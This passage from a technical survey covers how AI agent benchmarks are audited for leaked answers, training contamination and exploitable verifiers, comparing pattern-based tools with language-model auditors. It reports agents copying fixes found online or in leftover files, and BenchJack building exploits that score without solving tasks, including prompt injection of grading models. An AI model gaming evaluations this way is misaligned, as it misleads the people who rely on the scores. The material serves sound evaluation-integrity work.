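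An agent can discover that a fix exists even if it doesn't remember one. In one task from jq, a program for processing data, an agent tried to reproduce the reported bug with the copy of jq installed in its container. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and searched for the solution. On another task, an agent found a web page that mirrored SWE-bench, including the hidden tests and the reference patch.

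Material that gives away a task's solution is easy to find online. Yang and colleagues ran 40 web searches for 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Seven searches led directly to the solution, 23 led to part of it, and ten didn't reach it.

Hacking puzzles have the same weakness, because competitors often publish walkthroughs after a contest. CAISI found that GPT-5 succeeded in three Cybench attempts by using material from the web, and o3 in one. Hamin and Edelman, who led CAISI's write-up, estimate that agents succeeded through solution contamination in at least 0.3% of their Cybench logs and at least 0.1% of their SWE-bench Verified logs. The estimates cover models from 2025 and earlier.

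Blocking the network also blocks legitimate uses. CAISI's agents used it mostly to install software, and on security tasks they also consulted documentation. Under CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, coding agents therefore work offline, while agents on security tasks may install packages and visit a list of approved sites. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* acknowledges that some bug reports contain links or images that an offline agent can't open. If the missing page states a requirement, blocking the network fixes the leak but leaves the task's instructions incomplete.

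### Recall from training

A model may also remember the answer from its training, which is called contamination. Contamination and leakage can each occur without the other. An agent can find a leaked answer to a task written after its training ended, when contamination is impossible. A model may also remember an answer even if the evaluator has completely sealed the container. The same task may be contaminated for one model and not for another, so an auditor can't establish contamination from the task's files alone.

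Mohl and colleagues include apparent memorization under ground truth access, which makes sense for them because they look for its effects in transcripts. Separating leaks from contamination is more useful for someone repairing a task, because deleting a file fixes only the leak.

The clearest evidence of contamination still comes from OpenAI's test of whether three frontier models had memorized SWE-bench Verified content. Comparing success rates gives weaker evidence. Yang and colleagues gave models a bug report and the project's name, without the code, and asked which files the fix had changed. They matched each SWE-bench Verified task with a bug fix from the same project that wasn't in SWE-bench. GPT-4.1 named a correct file in three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the matched ones.

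A model that had memorized SWE-bench would show such a gap. But with only 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3-point disadvantage to a 23-point advantage, so the gap could be due to chance. A gap of zero would not have ruled out memorization either, because the matched fixes were also public and the model may have seen both. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorized SWE-bench.

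*DistDebug-Bench* (2026) takes extensive precautions against this problem but does not fully solve it. For its tasks about bugs in distributed systems (programs that run across several computers), the builders removed revealing discussion and later commits and disguised project names. They also scan each transcript for the original bug report's identifier, which the agent never receives. This scan would miss a model that remembers a fix without mentioning the identifier, and the paper acknowledges that such recall needs a separate evaluation.

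### What closing leaks does to scores

Cursor ran several models twice, once in the standard environment and once with history removed and the network restricted to software packages. Jain reports these pass rates:

| Benchmark | Model | Standard | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
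| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Leaks raise some models' scores more than others. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 beats Opus 4.6 Max in the standard environment but loses to it in the restricted one. On SWE-Bench Pro, the restrictions lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than a point. A leak can therefore have little effect for years, until a model searches for answers more persistently. Composer, Cursor's own model, had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, so the company had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the effect.

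Closing the leaks lowered scores by much less than the amount of copying would suggest. Jain reports that 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successes on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 400 of 637, involved a retrieved fix, yet the model passed only about 103 fewer tasks once the leaks were closed. Even if every lost pass had depended on copying, the model could solve roughly three quarters of the copied tasks without it. By the same calculation, the model with 351 copied solutions could solve 237 of those tasks (68%) without copying. IQuest-Coder-V1 lost 5.2 points, or 26 tasks, although 122 of its 500 attempts (24.4%) involved copying.

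Counting every copied answer as a failure makes the model look weaker than it is. The 3.97% score for SWE-Agent has this problem because it counts every task whose solution the agent could read as a failure, including any the agent could have solved on its own. Rerunning the tasks with the leak closed gives a better estimate.

A rerun also gives some idea of how much scores vary by chance. Dan and colleagues report such a comparison from *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the benchmark. With leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while 15 failures became passes. Chance alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, so it would explain about 15 of the lost passes. The closed leaks would explain the other 171 or so.

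Even these reruns don't isolate the effect of leakage exactly. A restricted agent loses access to documentation as well as the answers, which may exaggerate the effect. But it keeps whatever it memorized in training, so the restricted score can still be too high.

### A bug report that contains its own fix

Whether a fix in a bug report is a leak depends mostly on what the benchmark is for. The agent can see the fix, which gives it the answer. But people who report bugs do sometimes suggest a fix, so by CAISI's standard of realism the agent has no information that a programmer would lack. Mohl and colleagues call such reports "arguably allowable" but note that they make the tasks trivial.

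According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, whether a solution supplied in a bug report counts as a leak depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. It changes the task if the benchmark is supposed to measure whether an agent can infer a fix from an ordinary report, but it isn't a leak if the benchmark measures how well an agent handles the reports a project really receives. Smaller clues are common in real reports. Yang and colleagues dropped a pair of bug reports from their memory test if either one named a file that the fix changed, which removed about half of their 199 pairs.

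*DDBench* (2026), another benchmark about distributed systems, has a more precise rule because it tests diagnosis. It sorts the facts in a report by how someone would learn them. Facts that a user can observe, such as a server that stops responding, stay in the report. Facts that require a running system go into a separate file, which the agent receives only in some conditions. Facts that come from reading the source code, such as which function causes the fault, are removed. This may make the report less realistic, but the agent still has to diagnose the fault.

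### Source code the agent has to read

On CVE-Bench, agents have to exploit a known software vulnerability. CAISI originally told them not to look up more information about the vulnerability, then decided this was too strict because human researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it. The new rule lets agents download and inspect the code but not look up detailed analyses or working attacks. An agent with the code still has to find the vulnerability in it and work out how to exploit it, whereas a published attack would give it the answer.

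The CORE-Bench plotting script is also code that the agent needs, but one of its lines gives the complete answer. An agent can read the label in that line instead of spending hours training a model. The task is supposed to test whether the research can be reproduced, and an agent can't find that out without running the scripts.

### A secret key that the model already knew

Another CVE-Bench task involves D-Tale, a program for viewing data. Its public source code contains a fixed secret key that an attacker can use to forge a login cookie. Claude Opus 4.6 stated the key from memory and used it to pass. A human reviewer and two language models that scanned the transcript all graded this 1 out of 3 for severity, meaning a potential violation. Mohl and colleagues were unsure whether it was a violation or fair use of public knowledge.

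Neither the prompt nor any file had shown the model the key, so the environment didn't leak it. This may not be harmful contamination either, because the key is a fact about D-Tale that the model could have learned without seeing CVE-Bench, and CAISI's rule would have allowed it to read the same key in the source code. Knowing the key is part of the ability to attack software with a known flaw, but if the task is meant to test the ability to find such a key, the model skipped the work. To test that ability, an evaluator could change the key on the target server and give the agent the altered source code, so that the remembered key would fail.

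## Searching for flaws with fixed patterns and program analysis

An ordinary program can look for signs of flaws such as the leftover folder in the email task, WebArena's answer file and the future commits in SWE-bench environments. Pattern-based tools do this by applying prewritten rules, without using a language model. The rules range from a search for a single word to a mathematical analysis of everything a test could accept.

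### Searching for answers and marker words

One simple method is to search every file the agent can open for the expected answer. For the email task, a program would search the environment for the saved output from the tests folder. Searching for one address would match `contacts.txt`, which the agent is supposed to read, but searching for the whole output, with Adam, Mia and Zoe on consecutive lines, would normally match only the copy in the leftover folder. A match shows that the agent can read text that passes the test. The answer could still be leaked if there is no match, because the search would miss a compressed copy or one with commas between the addresses.

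A program can also search for marker words, which people tend to write near answers. BenchJack's list includes "gold", "answer", "expected" and "ground_truth". A search for "answer" would find WebArena's file, where the answers appear under the label `reference_answers`. But if the email task's author had named the leftover folder `tmp` and the file in it `out.txt`, the search would find no marker word.

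Searching a task's files for its answer can cause false alarms when the answer is short. If the answer is "blue", random letters would contain it about twice per million letters, since any given four-letter sequence starts at about one position in 26⁴ = 456,976. Matches are more common in real files because plotting code and web pages are full of color names, and a simple search also matches "blueprint". Matching only whole words would exclude "blueprint" but not the color settings. A chance match is very unlikely for the sorted email list, which is dozens of characters long.

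Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with marker words in *AppSci-Bench*. In their benchmark, a model interviews a simulated business customer and builds an agent for that customer. The benchmark then scores the agent on data the builder hasn't seen. Before allowing any scored run, the team scanned everything the builder could see in a trial run, including files, exchanges with the model and an event log. The scan looked for markers of privileged files, of pointers to the evaluation data and of leaked context. The team tuned it to miss fewer leaks, accepting more false alarms. It produced 348 matches on seven tasks, and people who read each match in context found no real leaks.

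The scan flagged the phrase "ground truth", which the builders had used for test cases of their own. A model naturally uses this phrase for the right answer to a test case it invents, but it could also label the benchmark's secret answers, and a string search can't distinguish the two uses.

The scan's precision was zero, but if the tasks really had no leaks, any hit was bound to be a false alarm, and the scan's recall can't be measured. Over-triggering also adds review work. Reading about 50 passages per task is manageable for seven tasks, but at the same rate the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would produce nearly 25,000 passages.

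### Checking what the agent can reach

A program can also list the files the agent can open, without examining their contents. It starts the container, switches to the agent's user account, records every readable file and compares them with a list of the files the author meant to supply. For the email task, the author's list would contain `contacts.txt` and the ordinary system files, so the program would report the leftover folder whatever its name. This shows only that the agent can read the folder. The program would also report a forgotten but harmless note.

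Srivastava and colleagues build their environments from such a list. The builder gets a shortened task description with only the fields the team has approved. This is safer than deleting known secret fields, because a secret field that someone adds later stays out by default. A marker scan then checks the shortened description and aborts the run if it finds a match. The team also shares the builder's log files one at a time, not as a folder, because the name of another log would reveal that the customer is a simulator.

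A similar check for version history compares the date of every stored commit with the date of the bug report and flags anything later. It doesn't need to analyze the code, and it would have caught the outdated container images used for IQuest-Coder-V1's first score. It has to include commits that no branch points to, since Git can keep those too.

These checks miss answers that the agent can work out from something it is allowed to see. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, used file permissions to protect its private answers. Using BenchJack, Wang and colleagues found that an agent could reconstruct the answers from public data, a flaw that a check of file permissions would have missed.

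### Rules over a program's syntax tree

The verifier is also a program, and some of its flaws are visible in its code. For example, Python's `eval` function runs text as code. If a verifier uses it on text the agent wrote, the agent can take control of the marking. A search for `eval(` finds these calls, but it also finds `model.eval()`, a common and harmless command that prepares a neural network for testing, and comments that mention `eval(`.

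A parser avoids this confusion by turning the code into a syntax tree, in which every function call, comparison and assignment is a separate node with its parts attached below it. A rule can then pick out calls to the built-in `eval` whose input isn't fixed text. Semgrep lets users write and run such rules, and Bandit comes with ready-made ones for security faults in Python.

In the email task, the test's syntax tree would contain a comparison between two lists of lines, with no step that sorts them first. A rule could report every comparison of this kind, which would show that the test depends on order. But the same test would be correct if the instruction had asked for alphabetical order, and the tool has no rule for checking whether it did.

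The tool could report the comparison only if the instruction lacks words like "sort", "order" and "alphabetical". This would catch the email task, but checking for words is only a rough substitute for understanding the instruction. The tool would raise a false alarm if the instruction said "from A to Z", and miss the flaw if the instruction began "In order to contact our customers".

### Following data from the agent to the score

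Data-flow analysis traces a value through a program, so it can find cases where the value enters in one file and causes harm in another. A rule about a single line would miss the connection. Mariana Trench, Facebook's tool for checking Android and Java applications, looks for paths from a "source", such as text that a user controls, to a "sink", where that text could do damage (Facebook, 2021). In a benchmark, the source is anything the agent can write, and the sink is the score or a command that the verifier runs.

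Suppose the email test read its expected list from the leftover folder instead of its own copy. The agent could then change the expected list to match whatever it had written in `emails.txt`. If the folder were marked as writable by the agent, the tool would trace the data from there to the comparison and report the path. It could do this even if one file set the folder's location and another made the comparison.

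But every working verifier has a path from the agent's work to the score. The test is meant to let `emails.txt` affect the reward, so someone has to tell the tool which paths are allowed. The analysis is also approximate, so it may report a path that no real run would take, or lose track of a value when a Python test passes it to a shell script through a file.

A missing data path can also reveal a flaw. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to write a financial calculation in C. One test checks that the C functions exist, and the others call a Python wrapper, which can do the calculation without C. Data-flow analysis can show that no test takes a result directly from the C functions, but this is a flaw only because the instruction asked for C.

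### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A constraint solver looks for values that meet all of a given set of conditions. For many kinds of conditions it can also prove that no such values exist. Program analysis often uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which handle conditions about numbers, text and other data.

In the email task, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the three lines of `emails.txt`, each of which is Adam's, Mia's or Zoe's address (A, M or Z). The conditions for S, the correct files, and P, the files that pass, are:

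- S: x₁ ≠ x₂, x₁ ≠ x₃ and x₂ ≠ x₃
- P: x₁ = A, x₂ = M and x₃ = Z

In a search for values that satisfy S but not P, the solver might return Z, A, M, a correct file that fails the test. In a search for values that satisfy P but not S, it would prove that none exist, so the test never accepts a wrong file of this form. If the test only counted lines, the second search could return A, A, A, a wrong file that passes.

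This covers every possible file at once, which is much stronger than trying a few, but someone has to translate the instruction into conditions first. Someone who leaves the order out of S has already noticed that the instruction doesn't specify one. If the author thought alphabetical order was obvious, they would write it into S, and the solver would then prove that S and P match.

Solvers are more useful for questions about the verifier alone, such as whether it can ever award a 1 without reading `emails.txt`. Even then, a bug in the solver could make it report that a verifier has no such shortcut when it does. Mansur warns of such false negatives in a doctoral dissertation on finding bugs in SMT solvers and similar tools.

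### The Berkeley formal detector

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published an auditing pipeline that combines several of these techniques. Its "formal detector" looks for structural faults without a language model, using 12 modules based on syntax trees, data-flow analysis and the SMT solver Z3. In one benchmark, for example, the pipeline found that the submitted code ran in the same process as the code that marked it, so a submission could change its own score.

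The researchers assigned specification mismatches and answer leakage to a separate detector, which has 15 scanners that use a language model to compare task descriptions with test logic. Using a language model makes sense for mismatches, since the email task's hidden order is hard to catch any other way. It is less clearly the right choice for leakage, because a string search or a list of readable files can find some leaks with less computation.

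The pipeline audited 13 benchmarks and produced 45 confirmed exploits, each with working code that raised a score without doing the task. After repeated improvement, it also detected all 50 flaws in a catalog of known issues. Both results are for the whole pipeline, so they don't show how much the formal detector would have found alone.

### BenchJack's agent and its tools

BenchJack, which Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, uses a coding agent to lead the search for flaws, with pattern-based tools as aids. The agent first maps how the benchmark grades attempts, including every point where the verifier handles something the agent under test could have written. It then checks for eight classes of flaw and tries to build an exploit that scores highly without solving any tasks.

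The agent has five pattern-based tools. Two are Bandit and a set of more than 30 Semgrep rules written for benchmarks. Two others, a Docker analyzer and Hadolint, inspect the files that build and configure containers. The fifth, a "trust mapper", uses syntax trees to find where the verifier and the agent under test read and write files. The tools cover the eight classes unevenly:

| Flaw class | What goes wrong | Tools that cover it |
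|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the verifier share an environment | Semgrep, Docker analyzer, trust mapper |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | Semgrep, Docker analyzer |
| Remote code execution | The verifier runs text or code from the agent | Semgrep, Bandit, trust mapper |
| Prompt injection | The agent's answer can manipulate a language model that marks it | Semgrep |
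| Weak string matching | The verifier accepts answers that match too loosely | Semgrep |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The verifier skips a check or passes work by default | Semgrep |
| Trusting untrusted output | The verifier relies on results that the agent could have altered | Semgrep, trust mapper |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't need | Semgrep, Docker analyzer, Hadolint |

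Wang and colleagues don't rely on the tools alone because prewritten rules miss many flaws, especially logic errors such as prompt injection and gaps in the evaluation logic. For example, a rule can find code that returns a default value after an error, but someone may have to read several other files to learn whether the benchmark counts that value as a pass. According to BenchJack's instructions, the tools can raise false alarms and "false negatives are certain", so the agent has to check each hit by reading the surrounding code.

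BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws in ten benchmarks, concentrated in four classes: answers shipped with the test, remote code execution, evaluation logic gaps and trusting untrusted output. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. BenchJack also built working exploits for all ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine. The exploits prove that every benchmark had at least one serious flaw, but they don't confirm each of the 219 findings.

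BenchJack searches for ways to gain points without earning them, so none of the eight classes covers a test that rejects correct work. The leftover folder in the email task would count as an answer shipped with the test, but the hidden requirement for alphabetical order fits none of them. BenchJack's accompanying checklist recommends exact or near-exact matching for short answers. This is good advice for preventing tests from accepting wrong answers, but the email test is already so exact that it rejects correct ones.

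### Cost, repeatability and coverage

Once someone has written a rule, it takes little effort to run. The security company Trail of Bits publishes *semgrep-rules*, a collection of fast checks that developers can add to continuous integration, which runs automatically whenever someone changes a project's code. Benchmark maintainers can likewise check every revision of every task. If someone rebuilt the email task's container from an old copy and brought the leftover folder back, the next check would catch it.

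A deterministic tool also gives the same findings every time it applies the same rules to the same files, so a new finding means that the task or the rules have changed. Language models are less consistent. Tu and colleagues ran two of their five models only once, at a setting that adds randomness, and caution that the results may vary between runs. BenchJack is less repeatable than the tools it uses because its agent chooses which of them to run.

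A tool can also apply a rule to every file, however many there are. If a search for exact copies of the saved output works correctly and finds none, then none of the files it read contains one. This guarantee is narrow, but a language model's report of no leak doesn't provide even that, because the model may have overlooked a file. A fixed rule also can't have memorized a benchmark, whereas a language model may seem better at finding flaws in a famous benchmark than it would in a new one because it has memorized published accounts of them.

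Auditors can get these benefits while still using a language model. In BenchGuard, deterministic checks run in parallel with the model's review of each task, and Tu and colleagues kept them on in every audit. The two mismatches from ScienceAgentBench suggest how the work could be divided between the checks and the model. A program could extract `ecg_1000hz.csv` from the instruction and `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv` from the reference solution and report that the names differ. To find the other mismatch, it would need a rule that "Foscarnet" isn't a valid SMILES string and a way to determine from the instruction that the rule applied.

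## Language models that read a task and look for flaws

A language model that reads both the instruction and the script of the SMILES task can notice that they conflict, even if nobody has written a rule about drug names. Auditors therefore give a model a task's instruction, reference solution, tests and environment, and ask it to find conflicts among them. This is a static audit, because the model reads the files and no agent attempts the task.

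### What a comparison finds in the email task

Each part of the email task looks reasonable by itself. The reference solution does what the instruction asks, and many tests compare an agent's work with saved output. A reviewer that compares the parts with one another should report two findings:

| Finding | Evidence | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| The test requires an order that the instruction doesn't state | The instruction asks only for one address per line, the reference solution sorts them, and the test compares line by line | State the order, or make the test ignore it |
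| The agent can read the expected answer | A file in the leftover folder is identical to the test's saved output | Delete the folder |

To report the hidden ordering requirement, the model has to detect that `sort -u` also sorts, which the instruction doesn't call for, and that the test requires sorted output. If the test did not check order, the extra sorting would be harmless.

### BenchGuard, one call per task

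BenchGuard, the tool that Tu and colleagues built, makes this comparison in a single call to a language model. The prompt includes the instruction, the reference program and evaluation script with numbered lines, a description of the input data, and details of the environment. The model works through six phases:

1. Work out from the instruction what the agent should produce.
2. Trace the reference program line by line, checking its method, data and output format.
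3. Trace the evaluation script, checking that it measures what the instruction asks and accepts every valid format.
4. Look for missing, contradictory or impossible requirements in the instruction.
5. Check the environment for wrong file paths, missing software and insufficient resources.
6. Merge duplicate findings, split compound ones and write the report.

Phase 4 filters out harmless omissions. The model should ignore file and column names missing from the instruction, because an agent can find them in the data. It should report a missing statistical method or cutoff, which the agent can't look up. In the email task, `contacts.txt` doesn't reveal the required order, but the saved output in the leftover folder does. A reviewer could therefore wrongly conclude that the order is discoverable, and the leak would hide the mismatch.

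In phase 6, the model applies a "one-fix test", which treats two problems as the same if fixing one would make the other disappear. For example, the model might have noted that the reference solution sorts without being told to, that the test rejects five of the six correct orders, and that the instruction doesn't mention order. Adding "in alphabetical order" to the instruction would resolve all three, so they count as one finding. Without this test, a model could report one flaw three times and appear more thorough than it was. The "split test" separates problems that need different fixes. If the model had combined the hidden order and the leftover folder in one finding, it would have to split them, because deleting the folder wouldn't tell an agent which order to use.

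The model gives each finding a severity label. "Critical" means the task is impossible or fundamentally broken, "high" means valid solutions are graded incorrectly, "medium" means some valid approaches are graded incorrectly, and "low" means the problem is minor or an edge case. The model also estimates the probability that the flaw is real. BenchGuard labels a finding "confirmed" at 0.8 or above, "likely" from 0.55 up to 0.8, and "possible" from 0.3 up to 0.55, and drops anything lower.

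The model is supposed to label a finding "confirmed" when a specific line contradicts a specific statement in the instruction. The name is misleading, because nobody has checked the finding at this stage. The hidden order in the email task would probably be only "likely", since the instruction doesn't specify an order that the test could contradict. Tu and colleagues caution that the labels aren't calibrated, so there is no reason to expect 80% of findings with a confidence of 0.8 to be real.

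BenchGuard is less suited to finding leaks. It loads text files from the environment folder, so the model might detect the saved output. But none of the 14 subcategories of flaw covers an answer that the agent can access, so the model would have to put the leak in a subcategory that doesn't fit or leave it out.

Auditing 50 BIXBench tasks with five models cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. The cheapest model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, cost $0.53, and the most expensive, Claude Opus 4.6, cost $5.98. The five models produced 383 findings, including duplicates between models, and a person still has to read them. Each finding comes with a suggested fix, and Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve each fix before anyone applies it.

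### Auto Benchmark Audit, a collector and an auditor

Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), which Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran on 168 benchmarks, uses one agent to handle differences in how benchmarks store their tasks and another to look for flaws. For example, Terminal-Bench keeps each task in its own folder, SWE-bench keeps its tasks as entries in a data file, and many question sets are lists of questions and answers.

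The first agent, the evidence collector, downloads the benchmark's code and data and works out what counts as a task. It then writes and runs a Python script that lists every task in the same format. Each entry has the full instruction and reference answer, and the locations of the tests and reference solution. The collector also notes where the marking code is and what to check there.

The auditor, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, then starts a fresh session for each task. Claude Code lets the model search and read files and run shell commands. Under its prompt, the auditor must not judge a file by its name, and must return an empty list if the evidence doesn't support a flaw. For each finding, it must give a category, a severity, the problem, why it matters, the files that support the claim, and a suggested fix. The cited files make a finding quicker to check, although a claim can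 be wrong even if the files exist. In static mode the auditor sees only the task, while another mode also provides transcripts of attempts.

The auditor judges a task flawed if most of five hypothetical competent developers, given the instruction but not the tests, would write solutions that the tests reject. This criterion could miss the hidden order in the email task, because if three of the five used `sort -u`, most would pass, even though the other two might fail with correct files. ABA's rubric also counts a flaw when two competent developers could reasonably disagree about the instruction and the tests accept only one reading. That criterion would catch the email task, so the verdict could depend on which criterion the model applied.

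The hidden order would probably count as a minor issue in ABA, because some developers, though not all, would choose the required order. The same flaw seems to rate "high" on BenchGuard's scale, so counts of severe flaws from the two tools are not comparable.

Audits cost about $0.60 per task on average in samples from six benchmarks, ranging from $0.40 to $0.80. At that price, auditing a benchmark of 500 tasks would cost about $300.

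### Three other pipelines

For the artifact audit of SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues had an agent compare each instruction with the reference patch and the list of graded tests, without running anything. It looked for six patterns:

- The tests require something that the instruction doesn't mention.
- The tests contradict the instruction.
- The instruction contains details copied from the tests or the solution.
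- The patch changes behavior that no graded test checks.
- The tests read a data file that nobody has created.
- The list of graded tests names a whole file instead of individual tests.

The last two patterns are faults in how the tests are set up. A reviewer that only checked whether the tests matched the instruction could easily miss them. For example, when the list names a whole file, one unreliable or unrelated test in that file can cause a correct patch to fail. The six patterns would cover the hidden order in the email task but not the leftover folder, because the only pattern for leaks concerns the instruction.

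The agent's flags went to a human auditor, who marked the most important cases, and 161 of the 731 tasks ended up flagged. An earlier automated audit had flagged 387 tasks, which engineers revised and re-audited until about 700 of the 731 passed, so at least about 130 of the 161 tasks had passed that audit. Some of the new flags were wrong, but a pass from one automated reviewer is still weak evidence that a task is sound.

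*AgentSuite* introduces component-based benchmark auditing (COBA), which divides a task into the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. Rule-based checks and a language model then look for conflicts between these parts. Checking the tools matters when agents look things up or take actions through other software. Suppose a user asks to cancel an order and the expected action is a cancellation, but the order-lookup tool wrongly lists the order as shipped. An agent that trusts the tool would fail, and a reviewer who compared only the request with the expected action would not notice the flaw.

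The Berkeley pipeline instead splits the language model's work among 15 specialized scanners, so it would search for the hidden order and the leftover folder separately.

### A coverage audit of Terminal-Bench 2

An audit can be simple. One researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instruction, files, reference solution and tests for each task in Terminal-Bench 2, and asked it to rate the test coverage from 1 to 5. The benchmark's builders had already put each task through an average of three hours of human review and used an agent to try to cheat on it.

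The model gave one task a 2 and fourteen a 3. The researcher reviewed these 15 tasks by hand, judged two to be false alarms, and lacked the expertise to assess three others. The remaining ten, out of the benchmark's 89 tasks, had real problems.

The lowest-rated task, `fix-git`, asks the agent to find lost changes to a website in its Git history and merge them back. The updated files were also in a folder that the agent could open, and the tests checked only the contents of the final files, so an agent could copy the files into place without recovering or merging anything. This is a leak like the leftover folder in the email task, and the model found it even though the question was about test coverage.

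In another task, `regex-log`, the reference solution violated the instruction by accepting some invalid IP addresses with a leading zero, such as 192.168.01.1. It still passed because the tests didn't include any addresses of this kind.

Giving a model all of the files evidently doesn't guarantee that it will compare them. In one of the false alarms, on `regex-chess`, the model reported that the tests missed some edge cases, but the tests covered them in a way that was hard to spot. In `extract-moves-from-video`, it flagged the tests for requiring only 90% accuracy, although the instruction stated that threshold.

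A coverage rating also measures only one kind of mismatch. The email task's test might get a 5 because it checks every line of the output, but the rating can't show that a test checks too much.

### One call or an agent with tools

A single call is cheap and gives the model all the supplied material at once. BenchGuard with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 12 cents per task, a fifth of ABA's average, although ABA's figure comes from a newer model and different benchmarks. But the task has to fit in the prompt. BenchGuard ignores binary files, and Tu and colleagues leave benchmarks built on whole code repositories to future work.

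An agent with tools can search a large repository and follow a test to a function in another file. This should help with requirements that depend on existing code, such as how the Django date menu handles other invalid dates. But the agent decides what to read, so it might check every file on the collector's list and never open the leftover folder.

Results so far don't show a large advantage for tool use. When both systems used Claude Opus 4.6, ABA exactly matched 15 of the 24 known BIXBench flaws and BenchGuard matched 13. They tied on ScienceAgentBench. The two systems also use different prompts, which could easily account for a difference of two flaws. Tu and colleagues also made a version of BenchGuard that runs inside a coding agent. Claude Code gave more exact matches on ScienceAgentBench, and OpenAI's Codex gave more on BIXBench, so the choice of agent may matter as much as using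 one at all.

### One broad prompt or several narrow ones

With a broad prompt, a model can notice that several symptoms have the same cause and report them once, but it may also neglect some of the questions. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), which examines language models that grade answers, describes a "halo effect" in which a model given several criteria tends to give similar scores on all of them. An auditor might likewise decide that a task is well made and then check its remaining parts less carefully. Graders can also overlook qualities that the criteria don't mention.

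With BenchGuard's broad prompt, models focus on some kinds of flaws more than others. On the same 50 BIXBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 reported 20 cases in which the verifier didn't allow for randomness, GPT-5.4 reported six, and both Gemini models reported none. GPT-5.4 reported seven cases in which the judge was tied to one approach, and the other four models reported none. Some of these findings may be false, but they still show that the models focused on different flaws.

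Using a separate scanner for each kind of flaw ensures that the model considers them all, but it takes more compute. If 15 scanners each read the whole task, the model processes the same files 15 times. Several scanners may also report the same flaw in different words, and someone then has to merge their findings.

Aggarwal and Hu use a reviewer that looks only for tests that require more than the specification does. When they replaced their detailed instructions with one paragraph, the share of known flaws found fell from 81% to 72%. Almost all of the loss came from GPT-6.1 Sol, while Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as before, so detailed instructions seem to help some models much more than others. A reviewer this narrow also misses other kinds of flaws. This one would not find the leftover folder, because it is never shown the environment.

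### Whether to show the reviewer the reference solution

A reviewer can find some flaws only by reading the reference solution. In ScienceAgentBench, the wrong ECG file appears in the reference program, and in BIXBench, a reviewer can see that the author dropped samples KL3 and WL3 only in the reference program. BenchGuard can run with just the instruction and tests, but then it can't check the reference solution for errors.

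A reviewer who has read the author's solution may treat its choices as obvious, just as the author did. *Curse of Knowledge* lists this as a bias of grading models, which often rely too heavily on a reference answer and penalize valid answers that differ. A similar problem arose when *TestJack* audited a task about adding alerts to a program called Updo. The reference solution resets a counter of consecutive recoveries just before it reports the value, so it always reports zero after a recovery. The audit produced an extra test that the reference solution passed and every audited attempt failed, although all the attempts had passed the official tests. The instruction could reasonably be read in two ways, and the new test accepted only the author's reading. *TestJack* uses such tests to show where an instruction needs clarifying and doesn't penalize attempts for failing them.

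Aggarwal and Hu left the reference fix out of their prompt to avoid this bias, then tested the effect of adding it. The fix changed the verdict on 5 of 138 tasks, while repeating the original prompt changed 6, so the fix had no measurable effect on accuracy. It made their two models agree more often, raising Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, from 0.78 to 0.87. The fix may have resolved real uncertainty, or both models may have adopted its author's reading of the task.

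Hiding the reference solution may make little difference because the tests often reveal the same choices. In the email task, a reviewer that never saw `sort -u` would still see the saved output in alphabetical order.

*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that asks agents to build a whole program from a written specification, divides the material between two reviewers. The "Spec Fairness" reviewer sees the specification and tests but not the reference code, and checks that every tested behavior is either documented or a standard convention. The "Test Quality" reviewer sees the tests and reference code but not the specification, and checks that the tests cover the main features without depending on how the author wrote the program. This division limits the author's influence on judgments about fairness. However, neither reviewer can compare the specification with the reference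 code, so they could miss a mismatch like the wrong ECG file unless the tests also revealed it.

A reviewer can also work out the answer independently. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) had 12 agents derive the answers to six scenarios from the public rules, without the reference code. They agreed with the reference on all 60 decisions in each scenario, but the audit still found three ambiguous rules. Agreement can mean the agents and the author made the same assumption. An agent that independently chose `sort -u` for the email task would reproduce the saved output exactly and miss the flaw. *StreamDecisionBench* acknowledges that model auditors can share blind spots with the reference.

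### Adding a second reviewer

Terminal-Bench's maintainers describe a workflow with three roles in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026). One agent gathers evidence from the task's files, past attempts and community reports, an auditor labels the task, and a verifier reviews the evidence and the label. The verifier can correct the auditor's mistakes, but because it sees the auditor's conclusion from the start, it may look for reasons to agree. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) examines this kind of confirmation bias in judges that can gather their own evidence and, as its title indicates, finds that they are still susceptible to it.

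Aggarwal and Hu avoid the problem by having models from two companies judge each task separately and flagging the task only if both find a flaw. When Tu and colleagues combine their five models, they count a flaw as found if any model reports it. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms, but it would discard the seven reports of biased judges that only GPT-5.4 made. Accepting any model's report keeps those seven, but it also keeps every false alarm from all five models.

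## Evidence from running the task

A reviewer who reads the email task's files can predict that the test will reject a correct list in a different order. Running the test on such a list shows whether the prediction is right. Auditors can get this kind of evidence from a single command or from the transcripts of thousands of attempts.

### Reference solutions and empty attempts

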